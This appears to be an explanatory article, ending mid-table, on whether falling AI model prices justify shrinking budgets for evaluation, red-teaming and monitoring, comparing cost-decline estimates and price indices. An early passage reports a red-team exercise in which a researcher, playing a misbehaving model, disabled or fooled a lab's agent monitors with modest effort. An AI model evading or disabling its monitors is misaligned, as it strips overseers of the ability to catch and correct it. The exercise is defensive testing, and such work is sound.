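# Using falling AI costs to budget for safety work: how far the trend can be extrapolated

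## Safety work, AI prices and the argument for shrinking budgets

Organisations that build or oversee advanced AI models spend money on testing what the models can do, trying to provoke misbehaviour under controlled conditions, and monitoring the models once customers use them. Much of this safety work consists of running AI models, and the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen very fast since 2021. Anyone drawing up a multi-year safety budget has to decide how much further to count on that price falling.

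The models discussed here are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, computer code or commands to other software. A model that uses such commands to act over many steps is called an agent. The companies that develop the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are usually called labs.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. A run is one complete attempt at one task. Older evaluations resemble exams with an answer key, while newer ones give an agent a computer and a job that would take a person hours or days. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their agents, used six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR added eight open-ended challenges,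 ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

An evaluation's result depends partly on how much the evaluator spends, because many models score higher with more attempts or more time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

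Red-teaming means searching for a model's failures by acting as an adversary. Red-teamers, who may be people or other models, write requests meant to draw dangerous instructions out of a model, or stage situations in which it might deceive its users. The term also covers attacks on the safeguards around a model. For METR's risk report, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

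Monitoring runs for as long as a model is in use. A monitor, often a second model, reads the first model's prompts, actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and flags anything suspicious for a person to review. How well it catches problems depends heavily on what it can read. METR judged that monitors with access to its researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

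All three activities involve a subject model, the one being tested or monitored. An organisation can't replace it with a cheaper model, because the results would then be about a different model. Many also involve supporting models, which work as graders, automated attackers or monitors. An organisation can replace these with any cheaper model that does the job, and the savings can be large. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that grading in PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to replicate published research papers, costs $66 per paper with OpenAI's small o3-mini model as judge and would cost about $830 with the larger o1.

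### Who pays, and what the money buys

Laboratories monitor their own traffic. They also test their own models throughout development to see how each intermediate version performs. The research group EleutherAI published 2,464 intermediate versions of its small Pythia models, and Hugging Face cites an analysis which found that evaluating versions on this scale may cost more than the main phase of training.

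Governments pay for safety work through public institutes such as AISI, which tests leading models before and after release. AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. METR depends on donations and also has a small contract from the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them, so part of its model use costs it nothing and appears, if anywhere, in the labs' accounts. Academic groups tend to have the least money to spend. A single pass of a frontier model through GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, can cost $2,829, which Hugging Face notes may exceed a graduate student's annual travel budget. Auditors and journalists also commission tests, often of models that others have already paid to test on the same benchmarks.

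Besides paying for model use, these organisations hire staff. METR's head, posting as elizabethbarnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, called recruiting researchers and engineers "the central constraint" on its work and said that METR has to compete for them directly with the labs. These organisations also pay outside experts to write tasks, to judge whether an answer is dangerous, or to attempt the tasks themselves so that models' scores can be compared with human ones. For RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems, the comparison is based on 71 attempts by human experts.

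Computing infrastructure is a further expense, separate from the model. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and is allowed 24 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) for each, or 1,800 GPU-hours in all. At $1.50 an hour, the GPU time costs $2,700, and using OpenAI's o1-preview model brought the total to roughly $5,500.

### How providers charge for model use

Providers charge for text by the token. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English, but the ratio varies by language and by model. Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30 percent more tokens than its earlier ones did, so a customer can pay more for a page of text even if the price per token stays the same.

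A provider's list price is its published price per million tokens, before discounts. The two main prices are for input (everything the model reads) and output (everything it writes), and the output price is higher. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of November 2026 and OpenAI's *Pricing* as of September 2026, and apply to prompts of ordinary length.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
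|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.20 | $1.20 |

In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session runs on Claude Opus 5.5, a mid-priced model that costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The session uses 50,000 input tokens ($0.20) and 15,000 output tokens ($0.30), and hosting adds $0.08, for a total of $0.58. The same number of tokens would cost $1.00 on Fable 5.2 and a little over one cent on Haiku 5.5.

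Customers may pay for a lot of output they never see. Reasoning models generate text before they answer, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that these hidden reasoning tokens are billed as output. They can number from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. Customers can adjust the amount of reasoning, so two people who use the same model at the same list price can pay very different amounts for an answer to the same question.

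Agents multiply costs further. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps, and it typically sends the model the history of the task so far at each step. If each of 20 steps adds 2,000 tokens to that history, the final text is 40,000 tokens long, but the model has read 420,000 tokens in total, because it read 2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second, 6,000 at the third and so on. Providers reduce this cost through caching, a steep discount on text that the model has recently processed. The design of the scaffold still affects the cost. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 experiment called Exgentic in which costs varied 33-fold across agent configurations on identical tasks.

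All of these are costs of inference, the use of a finished model, and they recur with every use. Training, which creates the model, is a one-off cost. Hugging Face estimates that training one of the strongest language models costs $50 million to $100 million, while an expensive benchmark run costs tens of thousands of dollars. Most safety testing requires only inference, but a few benchmarks also involve training. Evaluating one new design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each and costs about $2,400.

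### List price, cost of serving and opportunity cost

An outside evaluator pays the list price or less. Anthropic and OpenAI both halve their prices for batch jobs, which don't return results immediately. Anthropic also negotiates volume discounts case by case and may offer academic discounts.

A provider's list price differs from its own cost of serving a request, which covers the chips, electricity and buildings used. Providers do not generally publish this cost, and list prices can change when it does not. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attributes part of the fall in prices to competition among companies that host openly available models, which reduced profit margins. A provider can also cut a price temporarily to attract customers. For example, OpenAI labels the current price of its GPT-5.6 Sol model promotional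 and guarantees it only until 21 November 2026.

For a lab, safety tests also have an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the company could have done with the chips. A hypothetical batch of tests might cost $100,000 at list prices and $30,000 to serve. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the tests cost the company $30,000 at most. If paying customers are waiting for the same chips, the company gives up $100,000 of revenue, and if the chips could have trained the next model, it may give up even more. A lab's safety team and an outside evaluator can therefore run identical tests at quite different costs, and those costs need not fall together.

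### The argument for dividing the budget

The fixed-capability cost is the least one must pay, at a given date, to reach a given score on a given task. METR (2026) treats an agent's score as a function of spending, *s(x)*, and finds the smallest *x* that reaches a chosen score. For pass/fail tasks, a related measure is the cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. An agent that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time costs $2 per success, while one that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs only $1.25 per success.

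The frontier cost is the cost of running the newest and strongest models on the hardest tasks they can do. It can stay high while the cost of matching an older model falls. Appenzeller found that the cheapest model able to match GPT-3's score on a broad multiple-choice exam cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $0.06 three years later. At that later date, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for its leading model, o1, the same price as GPT-3 at its launch.

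The case for a shrinking safety budget starts from the first of these prices. It has five premises:

1. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor *r* each year.
2. It will go on falling at about that rate.
3. Safety work can be done with models of fixed performance.
4. The amount of safety work stays the same.
5. Model use makes up nearly the whole bill.

Therefore an organisation can divide its safety budget by *r* each year.

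The number *r* is the annual decline factor, so an *r* of 10 means that prices fall by 90 percent a year. Appenzeller estimates *r* at 10, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 5 to 10. The research organisation Epoch AI found values from 9 to 900, depending on the task and the score.

A little algebra shows what work each premise does. Write the budget in year *t* as

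*B(t) = p(t) × q(t) + s(t)*

where *p* is the price of the model use that one unit of safety work requires, *q* is the number of units, and *s* is everything else: salaries, experts, infrastructure. Premises 1 and 2 say that the price of a fixed capability in year *t* is today's price divided by *r* to the power *t*. Premise 3 allows that price to stand in for *p*, the price that safety work actually pays. Premise 4 holds *q* constant, and premise 5 makes *s* small enough to ignore. What remains is

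*B(t) = B(0) / rᵗ*

If *r* is 10, a workload that costs $100,000 today will cost $10,000 after one year and $1,000 after two. If *r* is 5, the low end of the estimate in *The Price of Progress*, it will cost $20,000 after one year and $4,000 after two.

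## The cheapest way to reach a given score

The formula for a shrinking budget requires a value for *r*, the annual decline factor, and published values range from about 3 to 900. They vary partly because costs have fallen faster on some tasks than on others, and partly because analysts use different methods. Some track the price per token and others track the price per answer, which can rise even when the price per token falls.

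### From the price of a token to the price of an answer

To find a fixed-capability cost, an analyst calculates the minimum cost of reaching the target score with each model on sale, then takes the lowest of these costs. The analyst excludes models that never reach the target, however cheap they are.

An answer costs the price per token times the number of tokens, but a price list gives only the price per token. The table below compares three hypothetical models on the same exam, leaving out input tokens for simplicity.

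| Model | Output price per million tokens | Tokens per answer | Cost per answer | Answers correct | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 1,000 | $0.010 | 90% | $0.011 |
| B | $4 | 2,000 | $0.008 | 50% | $0.016 |
| C | $1 | 15,000 | $0.015 | 75% | $0.020 |

Model C has the lowest list price but the highest cost per answer, because it writes fifteen times as much as model A. Model B is the cheapest per answer but gets half of its answers wrong. If the target score is 70%, only A and C qualify, and the fixed-capability cost is A's one cent per answer. If the target drops to 50%, B also qualifies, and the cost falls to 0.8 cents.

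Token use differs by similar amounts between real models. On one set of tests, OpenAI's o1 wrote 44 million tokens where its GPT-4o wrote 5.5 million, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article on what the testing firm Artificial Analysis spends. Sometimes the model with the higher list price uses fewer tokens. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* notes that Anthropic's Mythos may cost five times as much per token as its Opus, but that Mythos solves the same problem with fewer tokens, which removes much of the gap.

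Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold, because OpenAI charges more for each GPT-5.2 token. Comparing the two models' token prices alone would give the false impression that reaching this score had become more expensive.

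The last column of the table is the cost per success, which *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) calls the cost-of-pass. Model B needs two attempts on average at 0.8 cents each, so a success costs 1.6 cents. Model A has the lowest cost per success of the three, although it has the highest list price.

Dividing by the success rate assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer at no cost. That is close to true for code that can be checked with tests, but false for a grader deciding whether a transcript shows deception, because nobody knows which verdicts to discard. The division also assumes that failures are random. If model B always gets the same half of the questions wrong, more attempts don't help. *Cost-of-Pass* therefore calculates the figure for each problem separately and includes a human expert as an alternative to the models, so a problem no model can solve costs whatever the expert charges.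 The paper also tested ways of spending more on each question, such as majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is used. Where such methods improved results only slightly, they rarely justified their cost.

### Estimates from 2024 and 2025

Appenzeller's estimate of a tenfold annual decline, from November 2024, is for the price per token. He took old prices from the Internet Archive, averaged the input and output prices where they differed, and found the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The price of reaching that score fell a thousandfold in three years, starting from GPT-3's price. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, he found a 62-fold fall by November 2024, or about 12-fold a year. He considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and he warned that developers can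 train a model on MMLU itself, by accident or on purpose.

In March 2025 Epoch AI applied a similar method to six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and people's preferences between chatbots. Taking the models in order of release, it treated each new record score on a benchmark as a threshold. Every later model that reached the threshold at a new low price added a point to that threshold's curve. For each curve with at least four points, Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price. The fitted prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. When Epoch used only prices from January 2024 onwards, the median rose to 200.

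The top of that range is based on very little data. The steepest line in Epoch AI's data tracks the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. The line has four points: $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, $6.00 in June, $2.19 in September and $0.12 in December. The last price is for Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored 53%, the same as GPT-4o. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own scores on this exam at around three percentage points. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have replaced it on the line, and the same calculation would give a factor of about 150.

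Epoch AI excluded reasoning models from the study because they generate so many more tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading. For six of its trends, it also compared the decline in token prices with the decline in the cost of running a whole evaluation, and found them broadly similar. The largest gap was in a trend where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost per evaluation fell 200-fold.

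By February 2026, other staff at Epoch AI were treating the study with some caution. They noted that it didn't account for reasoning models or for tasks where longer output is valuable, and they thought its results were unusually likely to be skewed by models trained with the benchmarks in mind. They roughly estimated that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the same range that *The Price of Progress* gives.

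Counting the tokens leaves the estimates almost as far apart. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder competition for high-school students. Work that costs $1,000 today would cost $41 in a year at the first rate and $310 at the second. Both are mathematics tests, so a budget that applies one rate of decline to all mathematics work could be wrong by a factor of seven or more after one year.

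The decline looks faster on coding tasks. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, receives feedback and revises its work. GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 per task in June 2023, and by mid-2025 the openly available Llama 3.3 70B could match it for $0.0014. Across all score levels, the cost halved roughly every two months, or fell about 64-fold a year. Different ways of fitting the trend give halving times from 1.67 to 2.37 months, which correspond to annual declines from about 146-fold down to 33-fold. A check on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, gave halving times between 1.0 and 2.4 months over a shorter period.

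The WeirdML figures pair prices from test runs in the summer of 2025 with each model's original release date, which is a weakness because companies hosting open models may well have charged more at release. The curves also begin when a model first reaches a score, so they mostly cover new capabilities. Epoch AI's later work suggests that the cost of these falls fastest.

### Epoch AI's estimate of September 2026

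The most recent estimate comes from Luke Emberson and David Roodman's report *The Plunging Price of Thought*. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise its results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The report includes reasoning models and measures the cost of a whole answer, which depends on both the price of a model's tokens and the number it uses. Pplware's Portuguese account of the report, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, lists the five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath without its hardest tier, a mock AIME competition, chess puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. At each date, the analysis takes the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The line through these minimum costs is the cost frontier.

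| Benchmarks or level of performance | Fall per quarter | Annual decline factor |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13 |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 |
| A level that a model has just reached | 66% | 75 |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

The annual factors come from compounding the quarterly falls. If the cost falls by 47% each quarter, 53% of it remains after one quarter and 0.53⁴, or about 8%, after four, which is a fall by a factor of about 13 over the year. Because of compounding, a difference of a few percentage points in the quarterly fall can change the annual factor from 7 to 10.

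Roodman and Bye describe the rate of decline as halving over two years, from 66% to 32%. The effect on a budget is larger. If a team spends $100,000 a year on a newly reached capability, its annual spending would fall to about $1,300 after one year if the initial rate held throughout. For a capability that is already two years old, it would fall only to about $21,000. A team that applied the average factor of 13 to the older capability would budget $7,700, little more than a third of what it needed.

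The reason the decline slows is unclear. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors and better engineering bring the price down. Pplware notes that the study did not test this explanation. It also reports that costs fell fastest at the start on only three of the five benchmarks. The 66% and 32% figures are averages over all five.

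The data may also explain part of the slowing. The detailed record begins in 2023, so only scores that some model had reached by about September 2024 have a two-year history, and these are the easier scores. This makes it impossible to fully separate the effect of a capability's age from that of its difficulty.

Chance differences in release dates can also make the start of a curve steeper. OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini together. If o1-mini had come out a day later, the data would show a sudden, sharp drop in the cost of every score that both models could reach.

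Roodman and Bye apply the factor of 13 to the past five years, but the benchmark data cover only three. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that they extrapolated the earlier years from the later trend and outside research. The method also assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest adequate model. Pplware reports the study's caution that real customers don't do this and so save less.

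### A 725-fold fall in the cost of an exam question

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. They write that OpenAI's o3, released on 31 January 2025, could reach that score for an average of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall in cost. The 75% measures performance above guesswork. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, so the model has to answer 25% plus three-quarters of the remaining 75%, or 81.25%, correctly.

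A 725-fold fall over 18 months is about 80-fold a year, six times the study's average rate. It illustrates how far the price of reaching one score can fall, but it is too far above the average to use as a typical rate in a budget.

The starting point is also uncertain. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, on 31 January 2025 and the full o3 in April. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, a French report on the study, places o3's result in the spring of 2025. Either the model name or the date in the summary is therefore wrong. If the model was the full o3, the fall in cost took between 15 and 16 months, and the annual factor doubles to roughly 165. If it was o3-mini, the date is correct and the annual factor remains 80.

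Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on Luna at its launch on 9 July 2026. At the end of that month, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%*.

Roodman and Bye's summary doesn't specify which price the $0.0004 is based on, but it is probably the lower one. At $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys at most 67 tokens, or about 50 words, which is very little for working through a doctoral-level science question. At $1.20 per million, it buys up to 333 tokens.

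If the example does use the lower price, the price cut accounts for a factor of 5 in the 725-fold fall, or about a quarter of it on a logarithmic scale. Everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 145. Counting from January 2025, the annual decline factor would have been about 32 on the day Luna launched and about 80 three weeks later, though the same models were on sale. Customers do pay the lower price, so the fixed-capability cost did fall. But one company's pricing decision more than doubled the measured rate, and extending that rate assumes more decisions like it.

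Latent Space estimated a much faster decline from the same price cut. At its highest reasoning setting, Luna scores 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. That matches GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship four months earlier, and Luna's tokens cost about one-thirteenth as much. If that rate continued for a full year, the token price for a given score would fall roughly 2,000-fold, but Latent Space advises discounting this figure because developers train for public benchmarks.

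It is also a price per token, and Luna can use many tokens on a task. At launch, Artificial Analysis put the cost of running Luna at its highest setting at $0.21 per task on the index, more than 500 times the $0.0004 in the GPQA example. Even after an 80% price cut, a task using the same number of tokens would cost about four cents, or about 100 times as much as the GPQA question. The cost of answering an exam question may therefore be a poor guide to what a safety team would pay to run a cheap model on its own tasks.

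### Tuned benchmarks and brittle models

These estimates all assume that two models with the same score are equally capable, but benchmark tuning undermines that assumption. Developers may unknowingly train a model on a benchmark's questions, or shape its training around the kind of question they expect. Either can raise the score without making the model better at anything else.

Suppose a model scores 75% on an exam for $1 per question, and a year later an equally capable model costs $0.20, so the true cost has fallen by a factor of 5. If another developer has tuned a weaker $0.05 model until it also scores 75%, the measured factor is 20. Tuning that inflated every model's score equally in both years would bias the estimate much less. The bias arises when tuning becomes more common or is concentrated among cheap models. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that tuning had become more common since 2024.

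The cost frontier makes the problem worse because it is set by the cheapest model that passes at each date. When many cheap models score just below a threshold, one with a lucky test run or some favourable training will cross it and set the price. Epoch AI compared 33 of its own GPQA Diamond scores with those from Artificial Analysis and found an average difference of 2.9 percentage points. The gap between Phi 4 and GPT-4o was well within that margin.

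Tuning probably does not explain most of the decline. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, an opinion piece on the 2026 report, argues that tuning alone cannot account for the result. The WeirdML figures give this some support, since costs also fell quickly on its small set of deliberately odd tasks, which developers have less reason to train for. It is unknown how much of the factor of 13 would remain on tasks that no developer had seen.

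Many small models get their ability from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the output of a large one. The small model can match the large one on familiar questions but fail on unusual ones. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost may be an artefact of testing with benchmarks.

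A GPQA score is weak evidence that a cheaper model can replace a safety team's grader, because the replacement has to agree with expert judges on the team's own transcripts, many of which are unusual. If the $0.05 model from the example above handles ordinary transcripts well but has to refer a quarter of all cases to the $0.20 model, the average cost is $0.10 per case, and the decline factor is 10 instead of the benchmark's 20. A team can measure its own decline factor by keeping a fixed set of transcripts with known verdicts and recording, every few months, the cheapest arrangement that still grades them accurately enough.

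The cost may stop falling sooner for supporting models that have to act as agents, such as automated attackers. Epoch AI expects that a model below a certain size cannot have strong general abilities as an agent, however it is distilled.

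## The average price at constant quality, and why estimates disagree

The cost frontier tracks only the cheapest model that reaches a given score. A quality-adjusted price index measures how the average price of the models on sale changes at constant capability. Economists usually measure inflation in a similar way, by tracking prices across a whole market and allowing for improvements in the products. The published indices for AI models fall by a factor of roughly two a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the price of the cheapest adequate model falls by a factor of 13 a year.

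### Two kinds of price index

A matched-model index compares each model's price with the price of the same model a month earlier, then averages the changes. A new model has no earlier price, so it can't affect the index until its second month. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (2023) warns that this method has selection bias because it covers only products on sale in both periods. The bias is severe for AI because developers mostly deliver improvements by launching new models rather than cutting old models' prices.

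A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality, and then compares prices at the same quality. In its simplest form, the regression is

*log p = α + βθ + δₜ + ε*

where *p* is a model's price in month *t*, *θ* is its capability, *β* is the extra (log) price that goes with one more unit of capability, and *ε* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The term *δₜ* is the general price level in that month, and its change from month to month is the price change at constant capability.

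A market with four hypothetical models shows how far the methods can diverge.

| Model | Capability | Price in January | Price in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| B | 70 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| C | 60 | not yet on sale | $0.50 |
| D | 80 | not yet on sale | $8.00 |

The matched-model index doesn't change, because A and B cost the same in December as in January. In the regression, ten extra points of capability double the price in both months. The fitted price of a 60-point model falls from $4 in January to $2 in December, so the hedonic index halves. A buyer who needs 70 points saves nothing, but one who needs only 60 had to pay $8 for model B in January and can buy model C for $0.50 in December, a 16-fold fall.

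### A fall of 40% a year, mostly in a few months

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) calculates both kinds of index for January 2025 to July 2026. It uses 21,024 monthly list prices for 3,208 models, most recovered from archived web pages, and 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The main results come from the 496 models with both prices and usable scores.

No benchmark covers all of these models, so the capability scale combines many benchmarks, much as examiners compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, have enough scores from both before and after July 2024 to link the older models to the newer ones.

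The November 2026 version of the paper reports that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms, or a factor of 1.7), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The matched-model index fell by 7% a year. Better models account for all of the quality-adjusted decline, since the average list price rose slightly while the average capability of the models on sale rose by almost one and a half standard deviations in 18 months.

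Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025. The largest contributor in February was DeepSeek-R1, a cheap reasoning model from a Chinese company, and the largest in September were OpenAI's small models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. The prices of models already on sale barely changed in either month.

From January to July 2026, the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. Extending the 2025 trend would have predicted a fall of about 40% over those seven months. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to such a short and uneven period does not support a forecast. The index probably misses OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, which came just as the period ended.

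The paper's first version gave a faster decline of 0.73 a year, which readers may still find quoted. That version included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index dropped sharply that month, but the median price change was zero among 203 models with prices in both July and August. Zhu concluded that the drop came from the change of source and ended the main series in July.

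### Why a reliable ranking can give an unreliable rate

A hedonic index depends on an accurate measure of capability, and developers may have trained their models on some of the anchor benchmarks. The direct way to check for this contamination is to compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication. This comparison wasn't possible for seven of the ten anchors because nearly every model was released after the benchmark.

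Zhu therefore tested whether models from different years with the same estimated capability performed differently on each anchor. They did on six of the nine anchors for which the data allowed a test. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

Removing the six suspect benchmarks and rebuilding the scale left the ranking of models almost unchanged (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated price decline changed much more. The table gives the estimated annual price decline under three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability.

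| Treatment of uncertain capability estimates | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 20 plausible values for each model (chosen in advance) | 40% | 29% |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average of models first priced in the same month | 53% | 30% |
| Treat every estimate as exact | 59% | 32% |

Zhu does not know which treatment is correct. Under the one chosen in advance, the difference between 40% and 29% is too uncertain to show that removing the benchmarks slowed the estimated decline, but the slowdown is clear under the other two. Without the suspect anchors, two of the three intervals include the possibility that prices did not fall.

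The rate can change while the ranking stays the same because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another. Suppose that a new model replaces an older one at the same price, and that ten points of capability double the price. The new model ranks above the old one whether it is ten points better or three, but the price at constant capability has halved in the first case and fallen by only 19% in the second.

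In the actual data, removing the six benchmarks left the average gain in capability about the same but reduced the estimated value of that gain. With every estimate treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much on the original scale and 1.6 times as much on the scale rebuilt without those benchmarks. So even if removing suspect benchmarks doesn't change a leaderboard's order, it may still change a price trend built on the same scores.

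### The price of a completed task

Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed work by multiplying each model's list price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of this index, covering different months, gave annual log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48. The interval around each estimate includes zero, so the data don't show whether the price rose or fell. Zhu had claimed in the paper's first version that the price per task stopped falling, but withdrew the claim in the revised version.

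The token counts are the index's main weakness. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and the index applies them to all earlier months. About two-thirds of the observations therefore combine an older price with a later token count. If a model used more or fewer tokens in 2025 than in mid-2026, the index cannot reflect the difference.

These figures also can't be used to test the 13-fold decline that Epoch AI reported, although both measure the cost of a whole answer. The per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the cost frontier between April 2025 and July 2026, so most of the models responsible for the fast decline are missing.

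### Other measures of the market price

OECD price indices fall somewhat faster than Zhu's main estimate. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, report an average fall of 80% in two years for text, image and audio models. Zhu converts this to a fall of 0.88 a year in logs, which is a decline factor of 2.4. The OECD's 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports a fall of nearly 80% for text models between January 2024 and April 2026, which is a factor of about 2.0 a year.

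The OECD's *AIKoD data* method note says that when several companies host the same model, the OECD uses their average price. A single cheap host therefore affects this index less than it affects a cost frontier. The OECD also adjusts prices for hidden reasoning tokens. As written, the adjustment would make reasoning models look cheaper, although billing for hidden tokens makes them more expensive, so the formula may contain an error. The policy brief cautions that agents' heavy token use may raise the effective cost of using AI even as token prices fall.

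*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates how long list prices for input tokens take to halve. The half-life was 1.10 years for economy models (under $0.50 per million tokens), 1.55 years for mid-priced models, and 3.59 years for flagship models (over $5 per million tokens). These half-lives correspond to prices falling by factors of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2 a year.

The estimates are weak evidence about the cost of capability. They come from 62 hand-collected prices, with no adjustment for quality, and the fitted curve for flagship models explains only 3% of the variation in their prices. Sorting models by price also hides some of the decline, because a flagship model that drops from $6 to $4 no longer counts as a flagship. The sorting is inconsistent too, since Du lists GPT-4 as a flagship model but uses its $30 price as the start of the mid-priced trend.

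### Reconciling 13 with 1.7

The estimates of 13 and 1.7 differ in which models they count, whether they price an answer or a token, and which years they cover. The choice of models probably matters most. The index in *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) averages across levels of capability but uses only the cheapest model at each level. Its price per token falls 35-fold a year, far faster than any index of the whole market.

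*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models. It found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold, but the average price paid per token had stayed roughly constant because customers kept moving to better models.

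Zhu's main index weights all models equally, regardless of how much they are used, and fell a little over twofold during 2025. For 56 models with 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, a simpler hedonic index fell about 7-fold in a year with equal weights and about 21-fold when weighted by token use. This suggests that prices fell faster among widely used models than across all models on sale, though the intervals for this small sample are wide and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical.

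Looking only at the cheapest models doesn't close the gap by itself. In Zhu's own data, the lowest price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among those above the 75th percentile. The age of the capabilities may explain this. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a capability level, and these thresholds are fixed at their January 2025 levels, while the factor of 13 also reflects levels that models reached later.

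Measuring the price per answer instead of per token can raise or lower the estimated rate of decline. Korinek and McKelvey allow for responses growing 2.2 times longer each year, which cuts their estimate of the annual price decline from a factor of 35 to 16, close to Epoch AI's 13. But where newer models need fewer tokens for the same score, as on FrontierMath, the price per token understates the decline.

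The difference in periods seems to explain the least of the disagreement. The record behind the factor of 13 begins in 2023, two years before Zhu's main series. But a version of Zhu's index that starts in February 2024 falls more slowly than the main series, by 0.26 a year in logs, with an interval that includes zero. The OECD's figures for its earlier and later periods, 2.4 and 2.0, are also fairly close, though they cover different types of model.

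### Which rate a buyer should use

The choice of measure greatly changes a two-year budget. The table applies each rate to a workload that costs $100,000 today, assuming the rate continues and the workload stays the same.

| Measure | Annual decline factor | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest adequate model (Epoch AI) | 13 | $600 |
| Cheapest adequate model, low estimate (*The Price of Progress*) | 5 | $4,000 |
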